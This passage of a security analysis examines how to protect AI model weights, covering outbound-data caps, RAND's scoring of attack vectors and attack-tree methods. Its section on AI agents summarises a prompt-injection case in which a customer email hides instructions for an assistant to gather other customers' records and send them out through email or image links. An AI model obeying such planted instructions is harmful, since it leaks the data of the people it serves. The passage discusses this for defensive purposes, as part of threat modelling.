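That example treats the weights as incompressible. With the 32-fold compression that Brown and colleagues assume, 200 days becomes about six. But the example lets the thief use all of the outbound traffic before the checks begin, while Brown and colleagues allow at most 10%. Reducing that share to 0.5% would stretch the 188-day theft from a text-only service to about ten years. The checks were designed for text, so they would not close the much larger channel that images provide.

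The checks slow down only a thief who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind being caught can send data as fast as the connection allows, and may finish before anyone reviews the alert. Company A would therefore need both the checks and a hard cap.

False alarms could also be a problem. The study's abstract gives a rate below 10^−2, or 1%, but its list of results gives 10^−2 percent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token and Company A checks a billion tokens a day (an invented figure), the first rate would mean up to 10 million false alarms a day and the second would mean 100,000.

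Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't tamper with the trusted server or the logs, can't predict which answers the server will check, and can't signal in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. They tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on ordinary chatbot prompts. They acknowledge that a determined thief might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data.

### The bandwidth limit in the SL5 draft

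*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes limits on outbound data a formal control. The preliminary draft, which aims at RAND's highest security level, places the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves," isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware must limit the rate at which data leaves an enclave, so that the limit holds even if all detection fails.

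The draft leaves the limit on outbound data to developers, who choose one based on the size of the model and their own threat model, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales." An auditor could confirm that the hardware enforces the limit but would have no basis for rejecting one that was too high. If the draft also specified a minimum copying time and an assumed compression ratio, the auditor could calculate the highest permissible rate and reject any limit above it.

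Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is easier to meet in their main use case, a developer whose models mostly do AI research internally, because the enclave doesn't have to serve millions of customers. The developer can also save bandwidth by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

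The limit makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep their copies in step by exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model. If Company A opened a second site and each update was 1 terabyte, a single exchange at 32 kilobytes per second would take about a year. The draft requires developers to use encrypted physical media to move any data above the limit, and it acknowledges that training across sites "may prove infeasible" as a result. It speculates that some kinds of training might work with one physical delivery a day.

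Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to avoid this. The restriction has little effect on a developer with one data center, like Company A, until the developer outgrows that data center.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula gives the copying time only if the thief has to use the network, because the cap doesn't apply to data carried out on a drive.

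The cap must also apply to the total across all connections. If Company A limits its main connection but not the one administrators use for repairs, the thief will use the repair connection. Similarly, if ten data centers each held a copy of the weights behind its own 32-kilobyte cap, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in about 37 days.

Even a perfect cap only delays the theft, so the company still has to notice it before the copy is complete. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which would give Company A only a 31% chance of noticing a year-long theft. A 95% chance would require a daily chance of about 0.8%. A theft that takes years may be harmless even if unnoticed, because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it, though an old model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous.

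As Greenblatt points out, an intruder could also leave the weights where they are and run the model on the developer's own machines. The cap on outbound data would limit how much the intruder could take, but a few pages of instructions for an attack would easily fit within it.

The same problem makes a cap nearly useless for protecting research knowledge. The conversations that worry Brass-Gershovich and colleagues never pass through the weight servers, and written knowledge takes up little space. The documents in the Ding case, generously estimated at 14 gigabytes, would take about five days to send at 32 kilobytes per second. A 20-page description of a training method, at 60 kilobytes of text, would take two seconds. For copying it to take a year, Company A would have to limit its connection to about one byte every nine minutes.

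## Scoring attack methods against tiers of attacker

A cap on outbound data slows theft over the network, but Company A also has to worry about bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers all of these in a list of methods a thief could use, with experts' scores for how feasible each method is for each of the five attacker tiers. The researchers used the scores to decide which security level should first include a defense.

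### Building the list

The 2024 list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- *Running unauthorized code* (4), such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software
- *Compromising existing credentials* (4), such as tricking an employee into giving up a password
- *Undermining the access control system* (4), such as breaking its encryption
- *Bypassing the security system* (3), such as finding a forgotten copy of the weights
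- *AI-specific attacks* (5), such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- *Nontrivial access to data or networks* (3), such as wiretaps
- *Unauthorized physical access* (7), from planted USB sticks to a military takeover
- *Supply chain attacks* (3), such as tampering with a supplier's software
- *Human intelligence* (5), meaning spying through people, such as by bribery or by planting a job candidate

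RAND searched for a real attack that had used each vector. When it found no public evidence, it still included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that secret cases existed. It left out attacks that were less likely to be part of a weight theft, such as poisoning training data.

They interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national security staff, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

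The experts gave their own estimates, commented on draft scores, and then debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

### What a score means

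A score estimates the chance that one operation from a given tier succeeds with a given vector against one target. A 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, a 3 means 40% to 60%, a 4 means 60% to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%.

The target is an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to RAND's benchmark for SL1. If the vector bypasses a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume the company has that defense. An attack only has to bring the thief closer to the weights to count as a success.

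The estimate combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is hard or that it is unattractive. RAND thinks a military takeover of a data center would not be too difficult for a state but would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation, so even the top tier of attacker scores only 2. If a government came to see a model as decisive in a war, the score could rise even if the government's army and Company A's defenses stayed the same.

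RAND describes the attacker in two ways that don't quite match. The note under the table of scores refers to an arbitrary member of the tier, while the instructions for interpreting the scores refer to the member most capable of the attack. The difference could be large in OC3, which includes both crime syndicates and lone employees.

### From a score to a security level

RAND's rule is to place a control in the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on the attack vector the control counters. The table applies this rule to one vector per level. The last column, counted from RAND's scores, gives the number of vectors that first score above 1 at that tier.

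| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First control at | Vectors first feasible at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 | 10 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 | 14 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 | 8 |
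| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 | 1 |

Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch is easy, because attackers can use free or commercial toolkits that try known flaws automatically. An amateur in OC1 scores 3, so the rule puts the first control in SL1. RAND's benchmark for that level does include "moderately frequent" software updates, which become "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3.

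In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from a machine's physical effects, such as heat, sound, radio signals or changes in power use. A thief could use this method to steal the key that decrypts a model's weights, though many people consider it too slow for stealing a whole set of weights. The first three tiers score 1 and OC4 scores 2, so the first control belongs in SL4, where RAND requires protection against the simplest side-channel attacks. More advanced measures, such as adding electronic noise, appear at SL5.

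If Company A aimed for SL3, it would therefore have to keep its software up to date but could leave its servers unshielded. Leaving them unshielded is less secure than it looks, because RAND also cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment, well within the OC2 budget of $10,000. Price alone doesn't explain the attack's low score, which may reflect the skill required or the difficulty of getting close enough to the servers.

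In its 2024 study, RAND writes that eight vectors are likely infeasible for the first three tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while its table contains nine. The last column helps explain the difference, because the count is eight without military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5.

The column also shows that the rule contributes little to SL5. The rule alone would have added only defenses against a military takeover at that level, but SL5 adds a completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security. Those requirements come from the experts' judgment of how strong defenses must be against a more capable attacker, which the rule doesn't address. RAND acknowledges that expert consultation shaped the benchmarks and that the earlier steps did not directly imply them.

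### Where the cutoff causes trouble

RAND describes a vector with a score of 1 as likely infeasible, but a 20% chance of success is high for a theft that the company can't undo. A score of 1 also covers very different risks. Suppose ten independent operations (an invented number) target Company A. If each has a 2% chance of succeeding with one vector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If each has a 15% chance with another vector, it is about 80%. Both vectors would score 1, and neither would trigger a control at that level. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the rule doesn't account for the number of attempts.

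The scores are also hard to reconcile with the definition of SL1. RAND defines an SL1 system as one that can likely stop amateurs, and the target in the scoring exercise already has SL1 security. Yet amateurs score 3 on unpatched software, social engineering (manipulating employees) and exposed credentials. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, the minimum for a score of 3, and the attempts were independent, an amateur who tried all three would have a 78% chance of succeeding with at least one.

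This is partly because the scores count steps toward the weights, and an amateur who takes one step may get no further. But RAND also says SL1 is not enough for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers," a much weaker claim than the definition.

A more general limitation is that the scores describe attacks on a company with basic security. They show Company A which attacks it needs to defend against, but not whether the defenses at SL3 would work. To judge that, the experts would have had to rescore the same attacks against a company that had adopted those defenses.

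### Extending the list to research knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights. Their experts rated the feasibility of each attack and the strength of the defenses. The researchers then compared the two ratings to calculate "gap scores" and find where a security level was too weak or too strong.

The gap can be defined as the feasibility score minus the defense score. For Company A, experts might score the feasibility of criminals coaxing a training method out of a researcher at 4 and the company's defenses against this at 2 (all scores here are invented). The gap of 2 would suggest adding a control, such as teaching researchers to recognize these attempts. If break-ins scored 2 and the defenses against them scored 4, the gap of −2 would suggest that the company could spend less on guards. Both scores are opinions, so a gap score can show that experts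 consider a defense too weak, but it can't replace a test of that defense.

The 2026 list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six of them as new:

- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights
- risks from former employees
- elicitation, or drawing information out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside the premises
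- surveillance from inside the premises
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen

The paper describes the other 38 vectors as inherited, which understates how much the list changed. About eight of these had no entry of their own in 2024, including seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants. Password cracking, model distillation and about six other vectors from the 2024 list no longer appear by name.

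The experts' top concern was human intelligence, in which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include careless talk at conferences and social events as well as deliberate spying. The experts also thought several vectors were feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampering with open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

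The 2024 rule requires a control at the first level for a vector that amateurs can use. But in the 2026 benchmarks, procedures for departing employees first appear at the second level, and audits of outside software first appear at the third. The rule may still be satisfied for outside software, because Level 1 inherits a basic check on whether software is reputable. For former employees, the benchmarks seem not to follow the rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they used the gap scores to balance protection against cost, which may explain this.

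### The make-up of the 2026 panel

Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list their expertise as follows:

| Expertise | Participants |
|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 |
| Security leadership | 4 |
| Human intelligence attacks | 3 |
| Hardware security | 3 |
| Security product management | 2 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 |
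| Radio-frequency attacks | 1 |
| AI research | 1 |
| AI safety | 1 |

One AI researcher is very few for a study about protecting AI research. Security engineers can judge how easily someone could steal a document, but researchers can better judge whether a rival could use a half-remembered idea, or how much work would stop if teams couldn't talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later asked the workshop participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on their draft. That may have filled some of the gap, although they don't say how many of the attendees were researchers.

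Three of the twenty participants specialize in human intelligence, but I doubt that this explains much of why it ranked highest.

Only two of the 2024 panel's 32 members specialized in insider threats, and RAND reports that its experts also came to agree that insiders were a significant source of risk.

### Ranking attackers on one scale

Because the tiers are cumulative, a vector's score never falls from one tier to the next. A real attacker, however, may match a high tier on one vector and a low tier on another. For example, the government of the country where Company A's supplier is based might have few skilled hackers but be able to legally compel the supplier to change its software. That government would belong in OC4 for pressure on suppliers and perhaps OC2 for hacking.

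RAND replies that the tiers are thresholds along a continuum, and that readers should find the closest tier and adjust for any differences. Company A could do this by taking its scores from different columns for different vectors. But then it could no longer summarize its defenses as "SL3" or "SL4," and levels exist largely to provide a shared vocabulary. RAND argues that organizations that define their own requirements without common reference points can reach wildly different ideas of what robust security involves.

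The scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, the largest increase between neighboring tiers in the table. A rival that offers an engineer $100,000 falls between those two tiers' budgets, so the scores are of little use to Company A in assessing that threat.

### Insiders and crime syndicates in the same tier

RAND puts insiders and criminal groups together in OC3 because robust defenses against them require a comparable investment. It acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap, so its SL3 benchmark includes those needed against both. A company that meets the benchmark should be protected against either, though it may pay for some measures it doesn't need.

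The grouping causes more trouble at SL2, which leaves insiders out of its threat model even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that judges its model too unimportant to attract a crime syndicate still faces a risk from its own employees.

The 2026 finding that even amateurs can exploit former employees weakens the case for leaving all insider risk until SL3. It would make more sense to assess attackers' access separately from their money and skill, and to require some insider controls at every level. For example, requiring a second approval for full reads of the weights costs far less than most of what SL3 requires.

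### Averaging experts who disagree

The 2024 experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three lower tiers, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and the two state tiers. Their views on reconstructing a model from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND's table scores that attack 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, which may match almost none of the experts' opinions.

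One expert's score can move a control by a whole level. Suppose ten experts score side-channel attacks for OC3. If nine give a 1 and one gives a 4, the average is 1.3, which rounds to 1, and the first control stays in SL4. If one of the nine switches to a 4, the average becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, and the control moves to SL3.

The choice of experts matters because their opinions differ by professional background. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence group may know about attacks that others have never seen, or they may be used to budgets and rules that a company doesn't have, and averaging the experts' scores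 won't show which explanation is right.

The 2026 scores may be even harder to interpret. In one chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that experts rated each vector yes or no, and that the researchers combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. In the next, they say that experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. If the first description is right, a 3 could mean that the experts were evenly split on whether an attack was feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant that the attack had roughly an even chance of success.

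The 2024 experts also disagreed about defenses. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argued over whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. They also had a heated debate about limits on outbound data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap for the business, and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND still included hardware-enforced limits in SL4.

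RAND acknowledges these divisions and says that the scores don't imply agreement. It also rejected scores that the evidence directly contradicted. This check mainly catches scores that are too low, because a known attack can prove that a method is feasible, but a lack of known attacks doesn't prove that it isn't. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the experts share, and RAND warns that the scores may still be too low because experts don't know about every technique and states keep their operations secret.

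For the state tiers, the spread of the experts' scores is more useful to Company A than the average. If every expert gives an attack a 3, the company can plan for a moderate risk. If half give it a 1 and half give it a 5, the average is still 3, but the company should find out what the second group knows before deciding against a defense.

### Scoring one vector at a time

The scores also depend on how the researchers divide attacks into vectors. Suppose, for illustration, that an amateur has a 15% chance of fooling a Company A employee by email, 15% by phone and 15% in person. If these count as three vectors, each scores 1 and none requires a control at SL1. If they count as one vector, the amateur's chance of succeeding by at least one method is 39%, assuming the chances are independent, which scores 2 and requires a control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit this problem by including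 a vector only if it requires different security measures from the others.

Company A can't make up for a weakness against one of the 38 vectors by doing well on the rest, and an average score would hide the weakness that a thief would use. RAND notes that vectors from different categories can offer independent routes to the weights, so better protection against hacking doesn't compensate for a badly guarded building.

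The company also cannot calculate the chance of a longer attack by multiplying the scores of its steps. The experts' estimates already take into account whether the attacker can carry out any earlier attacks that a vector depends on, so multiplying would count those steps twice. RAND acknowledges that scoring vectors in isolation leaves out an attacker's ability to combine them creatively. It says the experts' advice on the security levels reflects this ability indirectly, but an outsider cannot check how much.

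### How quickly the scores age

RAND scored what was feasible in 2024 and marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: five AI-specific attacks, social engineering, and password cracking. It did not mark finding zero-days this way, and on that vector amateurs scored 1 and lone professionals scored 2.

AI has since made that kind of skill easier to obtain. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage at offensive hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available by April 2026 gave many more people offensive hacking capabilities, including people without special expertise. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a Google report that hackers had for the first time used AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

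If amateurs now deserve a 2 for finding zero-days, the rule would move the first control against zero-days from SL2 to SL1. The benchmarks would need a larger change, because RAND doesn't tell developers to assume that attackers may have zero-days, or require two independent layers of security, until SL3. A company that met SL2 as written in 2024 could therefore have lost much of its protection without changing anything. A regulator that adopted the levels would have to set a date for rescoring the vectors and decide how long developers have to comply when a control moves down a level.

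## Attack trees and attack graphs

RAND's experts scored each attack vector separately, so Company A can't use their scores to calculate what a complete theft would cost. An *attack tree* is a diagram that joins vectors into complete attacks. The root, at the top, is the attacker's goal. The analyst breaks this goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until they reach steps simple enough to estimate, which are called leaves.

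Engineers already used diagrams called fault trees to study how equipment fails. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) applied the idea to attackers, with a safe as the main example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an *OR node*. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. Those two steps meet at an *AND node* because the thief needs both.

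Company A might draw this tree for the theft of its weights (all costs are invented):

- Steal the weights (OR)
  - Bribe an engineer: $2 million
  - Break in remotely (AND)
    - Gain entry to the network: $100,000
    - Reach the weights: $600,000
    - Get the weights out: $300,000
  - Go through the supplier (AND)
    - Tamper with the supplier's code: $500,000
    - Get the weights out: $300,000

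The $2 million for bribery is the total cost of that path, including getting past the second approval and carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Finding the cheapest path

Schneier calculates the cheapest attack from the leaves up. An AND node costs the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. An OR node costs the same as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one. The remote break-in therefore costs $100,000 + $600,000 + $300,000 = $1 million. The supplier route costs $500,000 + $300,000 = $800,000, which makes it the cheapest of the three.

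An OC3 operation has a budget of up to $1 million, so it can afford the supplier route and can just afford the remote break-in. If Company A wants to stop OC3, it can require that every path in the tree cost the attacker more than $1 million.

The company can then compare controls by changing one leaf at a time:

| Change | Bribery | Remote break-in | Supplier route | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
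| None | $2 million | $1 million | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Tampering with the supplier's code costs $1.5 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Reaching the weights costs $1.6 million | $2 million | $2 million | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Getting the weights out costs $2 million | $2 million | $2.7 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |

Protecting the supplier's code makes the cheapest path more expensive, but the company still fails its requirement because the remote break-in costs exactly $1 million. A cap on outbound data works better because both network paths end with getting the weights out. If the cap raises the cost of that step to $2 million by forcing a thief to stay hidden for months while copying, bribery becomes the cheapest path.

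Company A can also work out how strong the cap has to be. Both network paths cost more than $1 million once getting the weights out costs more than $500,000. Above $1.5 million, a stricter cap adds nothing, because a thief would rather bribe an engineer. To stop OC4, with its $10 million budget, the company would also have to address bribery.

In a similar example from Schneier, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If better pay raised the bribe to $80,000, the thief would switch to making threats, so the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000.

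Besides its limited budget, OC3 has only ten people and several months. Schneier allows each leaf to have several values, so Company A could add time and staff to each leaf and rule out any path that exceeds one of OC3's limits. If the steps at an AND node have to happen in order, their times add up, but if different people can do them at once, only the longest step's time counts. Ordinary AND nodes don't record the order, so later versions of attack trees add an ordered AND.

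Each goal also needs its own tree. Company A's tree does not cover the theft of its training methods, for which the last step could require no more than a phone call.

### When the calculation is reliable

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines Schneier's diagrams mathematically. It treats an attack as a collection of leaves, and a tree as the set of attacks it allows. The analyst uses the branches between the root and the leaves only to organize the attacks.

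Researchers often focus on *minimal attacks*, which fail if the attacker leaves out any step. Company A's tree has three, one for each path. A thief who bribed an engineer and also tampered with the supplier's code would succeed, but the second step would be unnecessary, so the attack wouldn't be minimal.

Mauw and Oostdijk define two trees as equivalent if they allow the same attacks. Company A could redraw the network part of its tree with "get the weights out" at the top, joined by AND to a choice between the two ways of reaching the weights. The cheapest network attack would still cost $800,000, which is $300,000 plus the lower of $700,000 and $500,000.

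The answers match because adding a cost before or after taking the minimum gives the same result: *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). Mauw and Oostdijk show that if the AND and OR rules have this property, and the order and grouping of the children don't matter, an analyst can calculate from the leaves up without listing every attack. These rules qualify:

| What the analyst wants to know | At an AND node | At an OR node |
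|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Add | Take the lowest |
| Lowest skill level that is enough | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Best chance of success with one path | Multiply | Take the highest |

The cost of defense doesn't qualify, because the result depends on how the tree is drawn. Suppose Company A could completely block remote entry for $3 million, access to the weights for $5 million, tampering with the supplier's code for $3 million, or network copying for $4 million. An obvious method is to add up the cheapest block for each path. In the original tree, that comes to $6 million, or $3 million for each of the two network paths. In the redrawn tree, it comes to $4 million, which is correct because blocking network copying stops both paths. A company that used the original tree would overestimate its costs by half.

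Removing every node that costs more than a budget can still leave attacks that exceed it, although Mauw and Oostdijk also claim to prove that this method finds exactly the attacks within the budget. Suppose a thief has two ways in, for $100,000 or $600,000, and two ways out, for $300,000 or $700,000. With a $1 million budget, the analyst removes no nodes, but the more expensive way in and way out together cost $1.3 million. The error doesn't affect Company A's requirement, because the cheapest path is still correct. But if the company wants a list of the attacks OC3 can afford, it has to add up the cost of each one.

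Counting a shared step twice can be a more dangerous error. Suppose a thief also needs the code that runs the model, and can copy that code for $200,000 after entering the network. If the tree has one branch for the weights and another for the code, both including entry, the remote attack appears to cost $1 million + $300,000 = $1.3 million. But the thief has to break in only once, so the real cost is $1.2 million. The analyst can avoid this error by listing complete attacks and counting each step once per attack, although the list quickly becomes long. Ten subgoals joined by AND, with three options each, allow 3^10 = 59,049 attacks.

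Shared steps also complicate probabilities. At an AND node, the analyst can multiply the steps' probabilities if each is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked. In an invented example, a thief with a 50% chance of tampering with the supplier's code and then a 50% chance of getting the weights out has a 25% chance of succeeding by the supplier route. At an OR node, analysts usually take the highest probability, assuming the attacker picks the best path.

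An attacker who can try several paths is more likely to succeed than one who can try only one. Suppose Company A had ten suppliers, each offering a route with a 25% chance of success. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. But if all ten depended on the same outbound cap, which had a 50% chance of stopping every attempt and otherwise stopped none, the chance would be only about 50%. Bayesian attack graphs model such dependence explicitly.

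### Adding the defender's moves

Company A's tree represents controls only as changes in the attacker's costs. *Foundations of attack-defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues) introduced trees that show both attacks and defenses. The analyst attaches a defense to the attack step it is meant to stop, then attaches any attack that would defeat the defense, and continues until neither side has a useful reply.

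For Company A, the outbound cap would be a defense attached to "get the weights out." An attacker might respond by sending the weights through the connection that administrators use for repairs. If this lowers the cost of the last step from $2 million to $400,000 (an invented figure), the supplier route costs $900,000 and Company A again fails its requirement. Applying the cap to the repair connection too would raise the cost of the last step back to $2 million.

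The main benefit is that the analyst has to ask how each control might fail. In an ordinary tree, the analyst can enter $2 million for the last step without checking that the cap covers every connection.

### Generating graphs from system data

A tree is manageable when an attack has a few large steps, but a step such as "reach the weights" may consist of hundreds of smaller ones, since an intruder can move between many machines in different orders. An *attack graph* shows every route an intruder could take through a system to reach the goal. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, describes security testers drawing enormous graphs by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes.

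Sheyner and colleagues automated the construction of attack graphs in 2002. Longstaff and Wing (2004) include the paper in their report, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The program starts with a description of the network, including which machines can connect and which flaws they have. Each type of attack has effects and conditions that must hold before the intruder can use it. The analyst specifies what must never happen, such as an intruder gaining full control of the database machine, and the program finds every sequence of attacks that leads to that outcome.

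The first example had two machines behind a firewall, and its graph took about five seconds to build. After the researchers added two more machines, four more types of attack and some other details, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections and took two hours to build.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the method much faster by assuming that an intruder never loses access already gained. The program therefore only has to record what the intruder can reach, not the many orders in which the same steps could happen. It analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds, not counting the time scanners need to collect the data.

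They also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the users' workstations, but only one let an outsider in. An attacker could exploit the other three only after logging in, and the administrators trusted everyone who could log in, so they fixed only the flaw open to outsiders and avoided restarting the machines to fix the rest.

The assumption that intruders never lose access is sometimes wrong. At Company A, a noisy attack might trigger an alarm and lead the company to cancel the stolen login. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption, which makes the search for attacks much harder in the worst case, and uses planning software to do the search. It counts a network as more secure if no attack path remains or if the cheapest remaining path costs more, which is essentially Company A's requirement. The program also offers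 several sets of changes, so that administrators can choose the easiest to make.

For a large network that changes every week, a graph suits Company A better than a tree because software can rebuild the graph from new scans. A tree is better for bribery and supplier tampering, which a network scan can't detect. The company can use both by taking the cost of the tree's "reach the weights" node from the graph. Schneier designed trees to allow this, since someone using another expert's tree needs only the value at its root.

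### Trees for AI agents

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) uses attack trees to assess AI agents, which can read messages, run commands and use other software on a person's behalf. Its example is a deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that helps a developer run a booking service and answer customers' emails.

In one scenario, a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attacker has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out, so these two objectives meet at an AND node. Van hamme and colleagues rate each method's likelihood as low, moderate or high. They take the highest rating among the methods for each objective, then the lower of the two results.

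The researchers rated the risk at 9, the top of their scale. Running the agent's commands in an isolated container with no network access didn't reduce it. The container blocked one way to send data, but the agent could still use its email tool, which ran outside the container, or put the data in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would load automatically. The risk fell to 3 only when the researchers also assumed a list of approved email recipients and a filter for suspicious links.

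The same was true in Company A's tree, where attackers could still break in remotely after the supplier's code was protected. If Company A lets an AI agent work on the servers that hold its weights, it should add a branch for attackers who send the agent hidden instructions.

Taking the lower rating at an AND node is a rough substitute for multiplying probabilities, and it can overstate the risk. Two independent steps that each have a 50% chance of success give the attack a 25% chance, but the lower rating is still "moderate." Van hamme and colleagues warn that at OR nodes their method may underestimate the risk from several moderate paths. They therefore consider both the easiest path and the number of workable paths that remain.

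### Missing branches

A missing branch can make the result wrong. If a thief could steal a forgotten copy of the weights for $200,000 (an invented figure), that would be the cheapest path, however well Company A protected the others. The tree could also miss attacks that combine branches, such as buying an engineer's login and then using it for a remote break-in.

Schneier acknowledges that analysts can forget attacks and recommends giving the tree to other people to add to over several months. Van hamme and colleagues agree that a tree is limited by what its analyst knows, but point out that when someone discovers a new technique, the analyst can see which parts of the tree it affects.

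MulVAL can partly account for undiscovered flaws. The analyst can add a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn and check whether an intruder could then reach the goal. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing the flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. Company A could use this to check whether a single unknown flaw in its supplier's software would expose the weights. But MulVAL can only combine kinds of attack steps that someone has already defined.

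Analysts may also disagree about what belongs in a tree. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) argue in *An ontological lens on attack trees* that the method gives analysts little guidance on how to divide a goal into steps. The nodes can also mean different things. In one published tree about an industrial control system, a leaf is labeled only "Database," so the reader must guess what the attacker does to it. Oliveira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that two people asked to draw the same scenario would produce completely different trees.

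They propose basing trees on a formal vocabulary of attackers, assets, weaknesses and events. Company A could make a simpler improvement by writing every leaf as an action with a clear result, such as "copy 1 terabyte from the weight servers to an outside machine." It could also have two teams draw the tree separately and compare their branches before agreeing on costs.

### Guessed costs and attackers who adapt

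Company A's requirement depends on costs that it can only estimate and that vary between attackers. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that costs based on hiring others don't apply to an attacker who already has the skills, for whom time may be a better measure. RAND warns that states often develop tools once and use them many times, so another attack costs them much less than developing the tools did. If a state already had a way to tamper with the supplier's code, that step might cost it $50,000 instead of $500,000, and the whole supplier route would cost $350,000.

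Newer methods for generating trees don't solve this problem. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds trees for cases where a defender has spotted an intruder but doesn't know the intruder's target. The program uses the time since the last sighting to work out where the intruder could be, then ranks the likely targets. The researchers had no measured costs for the attacker's actions, so they assigned the costs themselves and did not use them to rule out any path.

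Company A can at least check how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the result. With no new controls, the supplier route would meet the requirement only if tampering with the code cost more than $700,000, which is 40% above the estimate. With the outbound cap, the cheapest path costs $2 million, so the company would still pass if every true cost were 40% below its estimate. A regulator could require a margin like this by setting the minimum cost at twice the attacker's budget.

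Random errors in the estimates tend to make the cheapest path look too cheap. Suppose two paths each cost $1 million, and the company is equally likely to estimate each, independently, at $500,000 or $1.5 million. The lower of its two estimates will average $750,000. Missing branches can make the cheapest path look too expensive, because adding a path can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Checking for missing branches is therefore usually more urgent than refining the costs of paths already in the tree.

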